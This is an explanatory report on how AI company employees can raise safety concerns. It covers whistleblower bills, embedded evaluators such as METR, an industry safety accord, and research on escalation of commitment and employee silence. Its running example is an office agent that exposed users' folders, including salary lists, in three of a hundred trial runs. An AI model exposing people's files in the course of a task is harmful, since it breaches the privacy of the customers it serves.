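US senators have proposed a federal law that would protect employees who report some risks that are not illegal. Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in May 2025 with five co-sponsors from both parties, and the Senate referred it to committee the same day. LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, the bill's page on an unofficial tracker, showed no further action as of June 2026. Grassley's office said that 22 groups had written to the committee's chairman in support of the bill.

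In June 2026, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote, because Congress treats that bill as one it must pass. A broader draft law from Rep. Obernolte's office, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), also has a section on retaliation against AI whistleblowers. Any proposal that Congress hasn't passed when its current session ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

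Grassley's bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who reasonably believe they are disclosing a violation of federal law or a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security. That threshold is much lower than California's 50 casualties. Workers could report to the Attorney General, a regulator or Congress, or to a supervisor or colleague with authority to deal with the problem. A successful claimant could get their job back and receive double back pay. Companies couldn't use a nondisclosure agreement to stop a protected report.

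Gitau and colleagues support the bill but find several weaknesses. The most serious for internal channels is the wording that protects reports of a company's "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger. An employee might have to prove both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate. The company could then use almost any response as a defence, even a cosmetic internal review.

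They also want the bill to address equity explicitly. Median pay for Anthropic engineers is about $557,000 a year, according to self-reported figures, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. Courts haven't settled whether back pay includes unvested equity, so the most senior people, who are best placed to notice a problem, could lose the most. Foreign staff may also lose the right to stay in the country if the company stops sponsoring their visas, which the bill doesn't address.

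Neither SB 53 nor Grassley's bill would protect someone who goes to the press or the public. Gitau and colleagues would allow this when other routes have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is serious and imminent. The fourth request in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* is similar.

The bill would probably do little to protect the engineer. A court might accept that exposed salary lists are a specific danger, but it would struggle to call them a danger to health, safety or national security.

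### Assessors and auditors

Since autumn 2026, some employees have had outside evaluators working in their own building. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members, with company equipment and workspace. METR publishes its results, but Anthropic can require some redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication.

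An assessor would be a useful person to tell, since METR's staff can understand a technical concern and don't depend on the launch for promotion. But neither company has presented its assessors as a channel for employees' concerns. In a September post quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the assessors would verify that the company kept to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of models and training. He didn't include hearing concerns from staff, although assessors would need some way to learn of the incidents they report.

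These arrangements don't stop an employee from talking to METR, but the employee could face retaliation without clear legal protection. SB 53 protects reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior or a covered colleague with the power to act, but an embedded assessor is not among them. Grassley's bill doesn't list assessors as recipients either. After OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute over sensitive information, a cautious employee would want written permission before talking to an assessor.

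Gitau and colleagues point out that Grassley's bill may not protect outside evaluators who report that an AI company has misrepresented test results, because these evaluators work for a separate organisation. The researchers propose protecting anyone whose written agreement gives them access to a non-public AI system.

Gyges, a newsletter writer, thinks METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it has too few staff, its people have close social ties to AI companies, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Those are good reasons not to treat METR as a regulator. They matter less if an employee only wants a competent outsider to read some logs, though the social ties might worry an employee whose complaint is about a friend of someone at METR.

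METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. If an employee's concern ended up in such a report, the conclusion might be published without the facts that would persuade others.

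On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's company, which includes xAI, signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: controls on models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. The committee receives reports from the teams running the controls and from the internal and external auditors.

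The companies have since agreed on dates, which Stan (2026) sets out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim for the board committee to have met to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

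None of the four layers, as Mascellino describes them, includes a route for employees' concerns. The board committee hears from teams and auditors, so an employee's warning would reach it only if one of them passed it on. The companies could easily fix this by telling staff they may talk to the auditor and asking the auditor to report what it hears to the committee. The accord would still be voluntary, and an employee whose company punished them for talking to the auditor would have no claim under it.

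### Leaks, missing context and candour

Companies have real secrets to protect. If an employee sends a regulator a description of a model's weaknesses and the document leaks, it could help a rival or a criminal. Anthropic says it uses evaluators partly because the need for secrecy keeps it from publishing everything relevant to safety.

To protect sensitive information, SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from California's public records law. Before passing a report to another part of government, officials must strongly consider any risk to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. From 2027, the Attorney General must publish an annual summary of these reports, using only anonymised, combined information. Bullock and Arnold recommend a secure government office for AI disclosures, so that companies know who is handling their information and employees know that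 someone will use it.

These measures reduce the risk of a leak but can't remove it, and they do nothing about disclosures to the press. That is a good reason to protect reports to regulators more readily than public ones, but not to let the company decide what an outsider may learn. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. That may well be true, but a company also has an interest in interpreting such a rule broadly.

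Outsiders' lack of context is a harder problem. OpenAI keeps safety discussions close to the project because judging a concern requires so much background, and a state lawyer reading the engineer's logs would have very little of it. Even METR, which had access at Anthropic, found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret it.

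Part of the answer is for employees to try the internal channel first when it is adequate, as the Right to Warn signers accepted. A regulator would then receive the company's explanation along with the complaint. Bullock and Arnold's proposed office would also need procedures for assessing reports, or important ones might sit unread. Insiders who aren't ready to report can use AIWI's Third Opinion service to ask independent experts questions anonymously, without revealing confidential information. The engineer could ask whether a permissions fault in three of a hundred trial runs should delay a launch like hers, and take the answer to her next meeting.

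An outside route might also make people less candid with each other. If any message could end up with the Attorney General, engineers may stop writing down half-formed worries, and managers may hold difficult conversations by phone. Launch reviewers and any later investigators would then have fewer written records to work from.

But some staff weren't speaking freely before these laws existed. The four current OpenAI employees who signed the 2024 letter did so anonymously, and Grassley's office argues that restrictive agreements discourage people from going to the government. Four signatures are weak evidence of how freely staff spoke across the company.

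Lawmakers can limit the harm to candour by protecting internal reports as strongly as external ones. *Digital Realty* held that Dodd-Frank's protection against retaliation covers only employees who have reported to the SEC, which gives a nervous employee good reason to call the regulator before her manager. A covered employee under SB 53 can tell her manager first without giving up any protection.

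## Whether a project's champion can report its risks

A hotline or a law won't help if the engineer looks at the three exposed folders and decides they don't matter. She has to judge her own product fairly, then give people bad news a week before a launch she has spent a year arguing for. Those who would leave risk to builders expect her to do both, while those who want a separate channel expect her to play down the fault, or see it clearly and keep quiet.

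Researchers have tested both possibilities, though mostly on students making decisions for imaginary companies.

### Sticking with one's own choice

Escalation of commitment means putting more into a failing project because one is responsible for starting it. The psychologist Barry Staw ran the best-known test of it in 1976. He asked 240 undergraduates at the University of Illinois to act as a financial executive and give $10 million in research money to one of a company's two divisions. They then saw results for the next five years and decided how to split another $20 million between the divisions.

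About half of the students made the first choice themselves, and the rest learned that another executive had made it. Staw also varied the results, so some students saw the chosen division recover and others saw it decline further. *Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993) reports that students who had made the first choice put 64.8% of the new money (about $13 million) back into their division after bad results, but 46.0% (about $9 million) after good ones. The bias was weaker among students who had not made the first choice.

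Armstrong and colleagues point out that this may not have been a mistake, since the students couldn't tell which division would earn more in future. They repeated the exercise with advertising and product design in place of research, using only people who had made the first choice. Across seven comparisons with 365 people, participants reinvested an average of 54% of the money after bad news and 55% after good news.

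*A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues, 2025) stayed much closer to the original, with 400 people recruited online. After bad results, people who had made the first choice gave their division $8.4 million, while people who had inherited it gave $7.0 million. After good results, the figures were $11.5 million and $9.0 million. Responsibility for the first choice led people to give more in both cases, but bad results led both groups to give less, which is the opposite of what Staw found. *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (Białek and colleagues, 2021) found no escalation of commitment among 365 people, who put more money into the more promising project.

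The engineer will probably lose some confidence in her agent after it exposed three folders, rather than become keener on it, but she will lose less than a stranger would. That difference would hardly matter if the agent had exposed ninety folders in a hundred runs. It matters a lot with three, because reasonable people could disagree about whether three is too many.

People show the same attachment when their own money is at stake. In *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* (2023), 51 people at a German university played 100 rounds of a game based on poker. Each new card cost twice as much to reveal as the last, and players could quit a round at any point. In half of the rounds, a computer made the first bets. Players were more likely to keep paying when they had made those bets themselves. In two further experiments, players were more likely to continue after their own bets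 than after bets that an algorithm had chosen optimally, so picking better hands doesn't fully explain their persistence.

### Responsibility or liking

Responsibility may not explain why people become attached to a project. Someone who chooses a project usually also likes it, so Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey (2009), in *Preference-based escalation*, tried to separate the effects of responsibility and liking. People who preferred the chosen project but had not chosen it reinvested about as much as people who had. Responsibility made no further difference once the researchers controlled for how much people liked the project.

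*Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) combined the results of more than three decades of research on escalation of commitment. According to *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions*, this analysis found that liking the original choice had a small effect, too small to account for all of the effect of responsibility. But it also found no difference between studies in which people made the first decision and studies that only told them they had, which is hard to reconcile with the view that responsibility explains everything.

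The answer affects who should receive the engineer's report. If her bias comes from being responsible for the project, her manager might be a fair judge as long as he didn't start it. If it comes from liking the project, he may be as biased as she is, and so may a launch reviewer who has been looking forward to using the agent.

Attachment also seems to affect how people read evidence. Schultze (2012) reports that people responsible for starting a project judged information they had already gathered in favour of investing more, and that this bias partly explained their persistence. The engineer might therefore read every log and still underestimate the risk, so having someone else read the same logs may help more than telling her to gather more data.

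The problem may be worse in software projects. *A Meta-Analysis Comparing the Sunk Cost Effect for IT and Non-IT Projects* covers 20 experiments on sunk costs, meaning money or effort that people have already spent and can't get back. Sunk costs made people much more willing to continue a project, and the effect was stronger when the project involved information technology.

Some evidence also comes from working managers. Schmidt and Calantone, in *Are Really New Product Development Projects Harder to Shut Down?*, proposed that managers would be especially reluctant to end a failing project if the product was truly new, perhaps because such products generate excitement. *How decision failures shape escalation of commitment* (Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester, 2026) cites the pair's later 2002 research as finding that managers often persist with struggling projects, particularly innovative ones,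 despite rising costs and poor forecasts. An agent that does office work by itself is this kind of new product.

All of these researchers measured whether people kept investing in something that was losing money. The engineer's agent may well make money, and her question is whether to launch it when it could hurt customers. Someone who is good at abandoning unprofitable projects may not be good at delaying a dangerous one.

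### Keeping quiet about bad news

Even if the engineer judges the fault correctly, she may not want to tell anyone. In 1970, the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser described the "MUM effect", short for keeping mum about undesirable messages. In their experiment, students learned that another participant should phone home about either good or bad news. The students were more willing to pass on the good news, even though they hadn't caused the bad news and had nothing to lose by delivering it. The engineer has more reason to keep quiet than they did, because she has something to lose by reporting the fault.

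H. Jeff Smith, Mark Keil and their colleagues have studied the same reluctance in software projects since the late 1990s. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How to Compensate For Overoptimistic Project Leaders* summarises their review of 14 of these studies. They concluded that complex projects "fail one day at a time", usually after many warning signs, and that the people involved may be overconfident or put a positive spin on their reports.

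Their experiments mostly rely on a simple account of how people decide to blow the whistle. Someone first judges whether a problem ought to be reported, then whether they are responsible for reporting it, and these judgements affect how willing they are to speak. The engineer might stay silent because she decides that three runs in a hundred aren't worth reporting, or that catching such things is the launch reviewers' job.

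In *Keeping Mum as the Project Goes Under*, Smith, Keil and Depledge (2001) varied how much damage would result from not reporting a troubled project and whether anyone on it had behaved wrongly. They asked about reporting both inside and outside the organisation. People who thought the news ought to be reported felt more responsible for reporting it inside the organisation, but not outside it. Other researchers repeated the experiment almost exactly and found the same pattern, except that the more responsible people felt, the more reluctant they were to tell someone in their own chain of command.

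If that second result holds up, telling employees that safety is everyone's responsibility won't be enough when they can report only to their manager. It would be a reason to let them report to someone outside the chain of command, even where managers are decent and competent. But it contradicts the original result, so it's a weak basis for designing a whole system.

In a laboratory experiment about a software project with an outside supplier, Park, Im and Keil (2008, *Overcoming the Mum Effect in IT Project Reporting*) tested whether fault and urgency affected people's willingness to report a problem. Both had a significant effect. Fault affected willingness both directly and indirectly, through people's judgements about the problem, while urgency affected it only indirectly. When the supplier was at fault, people could become more likely to tell their own management, as long as the supplier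 couldn't hide the problem completely.

Park and colleagues used "urgency" to mean that little time was left to correct a defect before it affected the customer. They suggest that managers stress this narrow window. A manager could do this by saying "we have a week left to catch anything that could hurt a customer." The OpenAI executives who told worried employees that testing had to move quickly were instead using a deadline as a reason to carry on.

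The finding on fault suggests that the engineer may be reluctant to report the problem with the folders. Her own team wrote the incomplete list of tests, so reporting it would expose a mistake she shares. She would find it easier to report a fault in another company's file service. A company could make reporting easier by treating a gap in the tests as a failure of the launch process, since the reviewers also approved the list.

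In matching experiments in the United States and in a country with a more collectivist culture, Tan, Smith and colleagues (2003) looked at two other conditions that earlier research had linked to silence: whether the organisation was likely to punish or reward bad news, and whether someone could keep the news hidden over time. The engineer could hide her bad news for months because nobody else has read her logs. If the company automatically sent a sample of every team's trial runs to the launch reviewers, she would have less reason to stay quiet, because somebody would probably find the folders anyway.

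Independence doesn't fully solve the problem. Auditors of software projects, whose job includes finding trouble, have admitted to censoring themselves.

### What it costs her to report

A calculation with invented numbers shows why an ordinary, fairly decent champion might say nothing. Suppose the launch is worth 100 points to the engineer, counting promotion, reputation and her team's future. If she reports the folders, there is a 50% chance that the company stops the launch, so she loses 50 points on average. She loses another 10 to reprisals, such as a cold manager or a worse performance review, for a total loss of 60.

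If she keeps quiet, there is a 5% chance that the fault causes a serious leak and that the company traces it to her. She would then lose 300, so her expected loss from silence is 15, a quarter of her expected loss from reporting. Customers would lose 10,000 in the leak, and their expected loss of 500 isn't part of her calculation.

Now suppose the company lets people keep most of the credit for a project they have honestly stopped, so that she would lose only 20 points. It also cracks down on reprisals, reducing her loss from them to 2 points. By reporting, she would now lose half of 20, plus 2, or 12 points. That is less than the 15 she would lose by staying silent, so she reports.

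| Situation | Cost to her of reporting | Cost to her of silence |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 60 | 15 |
| Reprisals fall to 2 | 52 | 15 |
| She keeps most of the credit for an honest stop | 20 | 15 |
| Both changes | 12 | 15 |
| Both changes, but she still takes the blame if the company ignores her and the agent leaks files | 19.5 | 15 |
| Both changes, but she believes the chance of a leak is 1% | 12 | 3 |

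Neither change is enough by itself. Most policies and laws concentrate on protection from retaliation, but this helps least, because most of what a champion stands to lose is the launch. A company could never punish anyone for speaking up and still leave its champions with good reason to say nothing. Burgelman's proposed safety net for venture managers was meant for commercial failures, but it addresses the larger loss, that of the launch.

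The company could instead punish silence more harshly. With nothing else changed, the penalty for a leak would have to rise from 300 points to more than 1,200 before reporting became the better choice, because a leak, and therefore a penalty, would occur only one time in twenty. A penalty that large would also give her a reason not to read the logs.

In the fifth row, the company launches half the time despite the employee's warning, and those launches still risk a leak. If she would still be blamed for a leak, reporting becomes 7.5 points worse for her, which is enough to make silence the better choice again. She therefore needs a dated record showing that she gave the warning and that somebody else decided to launch. An informal chat with her manager won't provide one.

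In the last row, her attachment to the project leads her to underestimate the chance of a leak, which she puts at 1%. A smaller error could also stop her from reporting, because reporting isn't worthwhile for her if her estimate is below 4%. Few people could tell 4% from 5% from three bad runs, so a small bias of the kind that Dhanda and colleagues found could undo the benefit of better incentives.

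This simple model leaves out her conscience. If she gave a customer's loss a little under a fifth of the weight she gives her own, she would report even under the original conditions. The model also assumes the company either stops the launch or allows it, although a three-week delay would hurt her far less than a cancellation. It ignores the possibility that she could try to fix the fault quietly, and it relies on probabilities that nobody would know in real life. It also omits the law, her loyalty to her team, her dealings with the same manager next year, and what customers lose when a useful product arrives late.

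### Asking how she decided

One possible remedy is process accountability, which means holding people accountable for how they make a decision. *Deescalation Strategies* (Simonson and Staw, 1992) compared it with other ways of reducing people's commitment to a losing product. People who expected to answer for how they decided put less money into the product, while those who expected to be judged by the outcome tended to put in more.

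Researchers who later copied this study's materials and procedure as closely as they could found neither effect. They tried again with a larger sample and a stronger demand for justification, and again found neither. This is unfortunate for companies, because justifying a decision takes little effort and leaves the project with its champion.

In a 1999 review, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that accountability makes people think more self-critically only under fairly narrow conditions. It helps if people learn, before they make up their minds, that they will have to explain themselves. It also helps if they don't know what their audience wants to hear, and if they believe it is well informed and cares about both accuracy and how they reached the decision. People who have already committed themselves are more likely to focus on defending what they did.

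The engineer committed herself a year ago, and she knows that her manager wants to launch. If he asks her to justify the launch now, she will probably write a persuasive memo in its favour. OpenAI's Compliance review has a similar weakness. It usually begins after somebody has objected to a decision, and by then the people who made it already have a position to defend.

The project's champion would be in a better position to report its risks if she had known from the start that an engineer from another team, whose opinion of the agent she didn't know, would question her about her tests. The engineer would need to ask what she had looked for, what she had found that the list didn't cover, and what evidence would change her mind. This questioning takes time the engineer could spend building a product, and teams may learn to give answers that only look good. It's still worth doing because it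 leaves a record, even if it does little to change her judgement.

### Deciding in advance when to stop

A stopping rule is a commitment, made before the results arrive, to end or pause a project if they are bad enough. It is easier to agree to such a rule a year before a launch than a week before. Simonson and Staw tried a similar approach. They had people set minimum targets for a product, below which they would change policy, and this also reduced their commitment to the losing product. This evidence deserves some caution because other researchers couldn't reproduce the same study's findings on accountability.

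Doerflinger (2017), in *Planning to deliberate thoroughly*, tested a gentler version using a poker-like task. A person plans to stop and think at a certain point, without deciding what to do afterward. Such plans can make people more likely to deliberate and to use new information well. The engineer's team could have agreed to halt work for an hour whenever the agent did something outside the test list and discuss whether it should affect the launch. This would cause only a short delay, but the same people, still attached to the project, would make the decision.

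A firm rule means the project's champion doesn't decide whether to delay a launch, but it will delay some good launches. Suppose the company requires a delay if the agent exposes files in two or more of a hundred trial runs. An agent with a true exposure rate of 3% would trigger the rule about 81% of the time. A much safer agent, with a true rate of 0.5%, would trigger it about 9% of the time. Requiring a delay after a single bad run would catch about 95% of the dangerous agents but also delay about 39% of the safer ones. Running more trials would reduce both kinds of mistake but take longer.

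The engineer's company couldn't have used this rule, because nobody had thought of file permissions. A rule broad enough to cover her case would have to be something like "delay the launch if the agent harms a user in any way we didn't test for". People would then argue about what counts as harm, and those most attached to the agent would make the strongest arguments.

Someone also has to enforce the rule when it becomes inconvenient. If the engineer's manager can waive it, the manager will be tempted to do so in the situation it was written for. It would be safer to let the team propose the threshold and require someone outside the team to approve any exception.

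### Letting someone else decide

If people are attached to projects they started, the obvious remedy is to have somebody else decide whether those projects continue. Researchers on escalation of commitment have recommended this for decades, and it is the reasoning behind dedicated channels.

The evidence only partly supports the advice to separate responsibility for the first decision from responsibility for later ones. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan (1989), one of the few studies to test this advice in a working organisation, found conditional support for it. Nickel and colleagues list a 2024 study of 208 people in which escalation of commitment was highest for goals people had set themselves, lower for goals others had assigned them and lowest for goals they had inherited. However, FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, a record of attempts to replicate Staw's experiment, lists a 2022 study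 of whether changing the responsible person helps, and classes its results as mixed.

A new decision-maker can also become attached to a predecessor's project. Gunia, Sivanathan and Galinsky (2009), in *Vicarious Entrapment*, told students that a previous participant had put $5 million into a division that then did badly, and asked them to divide another $10 million. Students who had first imagined the previous participant's thoughts and feelings put more into the failing division than those who had tried to stay objective. The same thing happened with a badly performing employee whom someone else had hired.

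In a third experiment, Gunia and colleagues had economics students, who should have known to ignore sunk costs, write about a time when they had worked either with others or alone. Those who wrote about working with others then invested more in a stranger's failing choice than those who wrote about working alone. All three experiments were small, with between 33 and 55 people, so the size of the effect is uncertain. If the effect is real, a launch reviewer who has had lunch with the engineer's team for a year may be almost as committed to the agent as they are.

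Gunia and colleagues recommend outsiders with as little connection as possible to the first decision-maker. But anyone with enough context to judge the logs has probably heard the engineer explain why the agent matters. A compromise is for her to write up the evidence for someone who works on an unrelated product, can question her, and doesn't report to her manager.

Separating the decisions has a less obvious drawback at the start of a project. The American Accounting Association's *Does changing decision-makers in midstream inhibit initial cost underestimates for capital projects?* describes an experiment by Alexander Brüggen and Joan Luft with 84 business students. In each round, two subordinates proposed projects to a superior, who funded one. The subordinates knew roughly what their projects would cost but could report a lower figure. Halfway through, the true cost came out, and either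 the same superior or a new one decided whether to continue.

The new superiors were more sceptical of failing projects, as the theory predicts. But subordinates who expected a new superior understated their costs by an average of 5.22 experimental dollars, about 43% more than the 3.66 for those who expected the same one. Brüggen and Luft's explanation is that a reputation for honest forecasts is worth less to someone who doubts that the next superior will continue the project anyway. If the same holds for dangers, an engineer who expects a tough reviewer she doesn't know to assess her agent before launch may overstate its safety when she first asks for a team.

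The experiment was about money, and the subordinates had private information that nobody checked until the project was under way. A company could reduce the problem by keeping the original risk estimate and showing it to the later reviewer. A champion who had played down the danger would then have to explain the difference.

People with no stake in a project also make mistakes. In the card games in *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions*, players who weren't responsible for the earlier bets were more likely to abandon hands worth continuing. Similarly, an independent reviewer may notice the three folders the engineer's agent exposed but never learn that the agent saves its users hours a week. Giving the decision to an independent person prevents some bad launches but also blocks some good ones. That may be worthwhile when a fault could publish people's salaries, but it wouldn't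 be for a clumsy email greeting.

### Appointing someone to argue for stopping

A company could ask someone other than a project's champion to argue against the project. The management researcher Isabelle Royer proposed this in *Why Bad Projects Are So Hard to Kill* (2003), a *Harvard Business Review* article based partly on failed products at two French companies, the lens maker Essilor and the building-materials group Lafarge. She argued that faith in a product can spread from its first champion until almost everyone shares it, and people then explain away bad results.

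Royer proposed an "exit champion", a person with enough standing to challenge that shared faith. An exit champion looks for hard evidence that the project works and, if there is none, argues openly for ending it. The role takes nearly the same skills as championing a project, including a willingness to be unpopular.

An exit champion would help the engineer, who could hand over the logs without also having to lead the push for a delay. The exit champion could routinely ask for the logs of every trial run, so that sharing them wouldn't look disloyal. The engineer could still leave out the worst logs, however, and the exit champion might not know enough to notice.

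Royer drew her idea from case studies, which can show how an exit champion might work but not how often one improves a decision. Markham's findings on antagonists give some reason to doubt that one would, since friendly opposition from colleagues didn't appear to affect whether companies ended projects. An exit champion would need more than permission to disagree. At the least, whoever decides on the launch should have to answer the champion's objection in writing.

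The company must also be careful about how it rewards the role. Suppose an exit champion earns 30 points for each launch stopped, has a 50% chance of stopping any launch, and loses 10 points to reprisals for trying. The exit champion gains 5 points on average by objecting, and so has an incentive to object to every launch, however small the danger. It would be better to judge exit champions on the quality of their evidence, including when they looked hard and recommended going ahead.

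Stopping too many projects by mistake could make later projects harder to stop. Nickel and colleagues ran two experiments with innovation managers, with 302 participants in total, and compared the effects of two past mistakes: persisting with a project that failed, and abandoning one that later looked promising. Managers who had abandoned a promising project expected more regret if they dropped another. Among those who focused strongly on potential gains, that expectation made them more likely to continue a failing project. If a company cancels a good product on an exit champion's advice, its managers may be less willing to listen next time.

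Companies also have trouble counting such mistakes. Nickel and colleagues cite failure rates from 40% to more than 80% for projects that companies in certain industries chose to pursue. But an abandoned product has no sales figures, so an exit champion who was wrong to oppose it may never find out.

In the engineer's case, the company can launch the agent with file sharing switched off, which is less disruptive than stopping the whole launch. A mistaken objection would then delay only that feature, by three weeks, and the company will learn from the trial runs in those weeks whether the objection was right.

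## Whether employees use the channels

The engineer could report the three exposed folders to her manager, the launch review, the compliance office or the hotline. Even if she has decided that they matter and that she can live with a late launch, she may tell nobody. Champions have special reasons for silence, but many employees with much less at stake also keep quiet.

### What people keep to themselves

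Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, asked 40 full-time employees about times when they had felt unable to talk openly to a boss about something that worried them. Thirty-four recalled at least one. Only about half of the 40 said they were generally comfortable raising concerns where they worked.

People had most often kept quiet about a colleague or boss who did the job badly, which 37.5% mentioned. Problems with how the organisation worked came next, at 35%, and 20% mentioned something unethical or unfair. One man at a non-profit said that when his colleagues found holes in the research process, they generally didn't tell the project directors. The engineer is in a similar position, since she has found a hole in the launch tests.

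When the researchers asked why, 30% of the employees said they feared a label such as "troublemaker" or "tattletale". Slightly fewer (27.5%) feared damaging relationships they needed to get their work done, and 25% thought speaking up would change nothing. Retaliation, such as losing a job or a promotion, worried 22.5%, and a fifth worried about embarrassing or harming somebody else.

Most policies and laws promise protection from retaliation. But employees cannot sue over colleagues who stop inviting them to meetings or think they are hard to work with, and a ban on retaliation does not help employees who expect their concerns to be ignored.

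Of the 34 people who had kept quiet about a problem, 26 said that colleagues also knew about it and weren't raising it either. Some had learned to keep quiet from a bad experience of their own, and others from seeing what happened to someone else. If a company handles one report badly, it may therefore never receive several later ones, and it won't know how many.

The interviewees were volunteers from part-time MBA classes at one university. The gap between 30% and 22.5% is only three people, too few to conclude that labels matter more than retaliation. The researchers also asked mainly about concerns that people had kept to themselves, and employees who did speak up may have been just as frightened.

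### Safety, unspoken rules and power

Psychological safety is a team's shared belief that its members can take risks with one another, such as admitting a mistake or asking an awkward question, without being punished. Amy Edmondson, a professor at Harvard Business School, popularized the idea with a 1999 study of 51 teams at a manufacturing company. She measured psychological safety with a questionnaire and asked people outside each team to rate its work. Members of psychologically safer teams did more to learn from one another, such as asking for help, seeking feedback and talking about errors, and their teams tended to perform better.

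Edmondson measured whether members of a team believed it was safe to speak up within that team, and the answers differed between teams in the same company. An engineer may feel safe raising a concern with the people she works with every day but have no idea how Compliance would treat her. A healthy average in a company-wide survey could also hide a few teams whose members are afraid to speak up.

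In 2011, James Detert and Edmondson published a series of studies on why people stay silent even under reasonable bosses. They began with interviews of 190 people at a large company, and found that many were following rules nobody had ever told them:

- Don't criticise something the boss helped to create.
- Don't speak up without solid data or a solution.
- Don't go over the boss's head.
- Don't embarrass the boss in front of other people.
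- Expect your career to suffer if you speak up.

They then surveyed people elsewhere and found the same beliefs, which helped to explain who stayed silent beyond what other known influences could explain.

Every route open to the engineer breaks at least one of these rules. Her manager backed the agent, and three bad runs in a hundred aren't solid data. If she goes to Compliance, she goes over his head. If she speaks up at a launch meeting, as OpenAI's policy would encourage, she will embarrass him publicly. People carry such rules from job to job, so even a manager who would welcome bad news may have to ask for it several times before anyone brings him any.

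The 1999 study and the later surveys are correlational, so they show which things occur together but not which causes the other. A team may feel safe because it performs well and nobody is angry with it. People who have decided to keep quiet may describe their boss as unapproachable to justify their silence. When the same person answers both sets of questions on the same day, a bad mood can affect all the answers.

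An experiment avoids some of these problems. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don’t Speak Up* describes three studies by Elizabeth Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan: a laboratory experiment, a survey of healthcare workers and a survey of employees in many industries. The researchers found that people often withhold concerns because they feel they have little power compared with others at work. According to IEDP's *Why Don’t Employees Speak-Up?*, this effect was much weaker among people who saw their supervisor as open to input. The experiment strengthens the case that powerlessness causes silence, but its participants didn't have to keep working with the same manager afterward. The surveys cover real jobs but can't establish the cause, so it is reassuring that the two kinds of study agree.

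### What hotline records show

Stephen Stubben of the University of Utah and Kyle Welch of George Washington University studied records from the internal reporting systems of more than 900 US public companies. These records are better evidence than interviews and questionnaires, which depend on what people say about themselves. The reports covered accounting, harassment, workplace safety, theft and similar matters. Stubben and Welch explain in *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) that they saw no names and none of the reports' text. The records came from NAVEX, which has also run Anthropic's hotline.

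According to Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*, Stubben and Welch measured how actively a company used its reporting system by the number of reports, how much information employees gave, and whether management followed the reports up. They then compared this activity with the lawsuits each company faced later.

Stubben and Welch found that companies with more internal reporting had fewer lawsuits and paid less in settlements. An increase of one standard deviation in use, roughly the difference between an average company and one more active than five-sixths of the others, was associated with 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 8.9% less money paid in settlements the next year. Over three years, the differences were 6.9% and 20.4%. Audit Analytics' *Considering Internal Whistleblower Systems When Evaluating External Risk* describes a later version of the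 study, which used nearly two million reports and also linked more reporting to fewer government fines. Stubben and Welch found no evidence that more internal reporting led to more reports to regulators.

The companies with the busiest hotlines were not the companies with the most lawsuits, so the number of reports does not simply reflect the number of problems. Edmondson found a similar pattern in a 1996 study of eight hospital units. The better-led units recorded more drug errors, apparently because their nurses were more willing to admit them.

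Suppose two companies each have 100 problems a year, and staff report 10 of them at the first company and 40 at the second. The second company looks four times as troubled, but its managers have a chance to fix 40 problems before anyone sues, compared with only 10 at the first.

Another possible explanation is that well-run companies both invite reports and behave better, and the reports themselves prevent very little. Suppose the second company has only 60 problems because its managers are careful, and its staff report half of them because those managers are also pleasant to talk to. It would have 30 reports, three times as many as the first company, and fewer lawsuits, even if nobody read the reports.

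Several of Stubben and Welch's findings fit this explanation. The companies that used their reporting systems most were older and more profitable, while those with weaker corporate governance or more signs of managed earnings used them less. Financial Advisor's *Whistleblowing can signal that your firm is doing something right* includes the remark that larger and more profitable firms "have more resources to throw at better governance". Researchers can adjust for profits and age, but they can't easily measure whether managers listen. Looking at lawsuits in later years doesn't rule out the explanation either, because a company that is well run this year will probably be well run next year.

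Stubben and Welch could only compare companies that already had a system, so they can't say what happens when a company sets one up. A better test would compare similar companies where something outside their control led only some to set up a channel. Europe's rules could make this possible, since companies with 50 workers must have an internal channel and a company with 48 is otherwise much the same.

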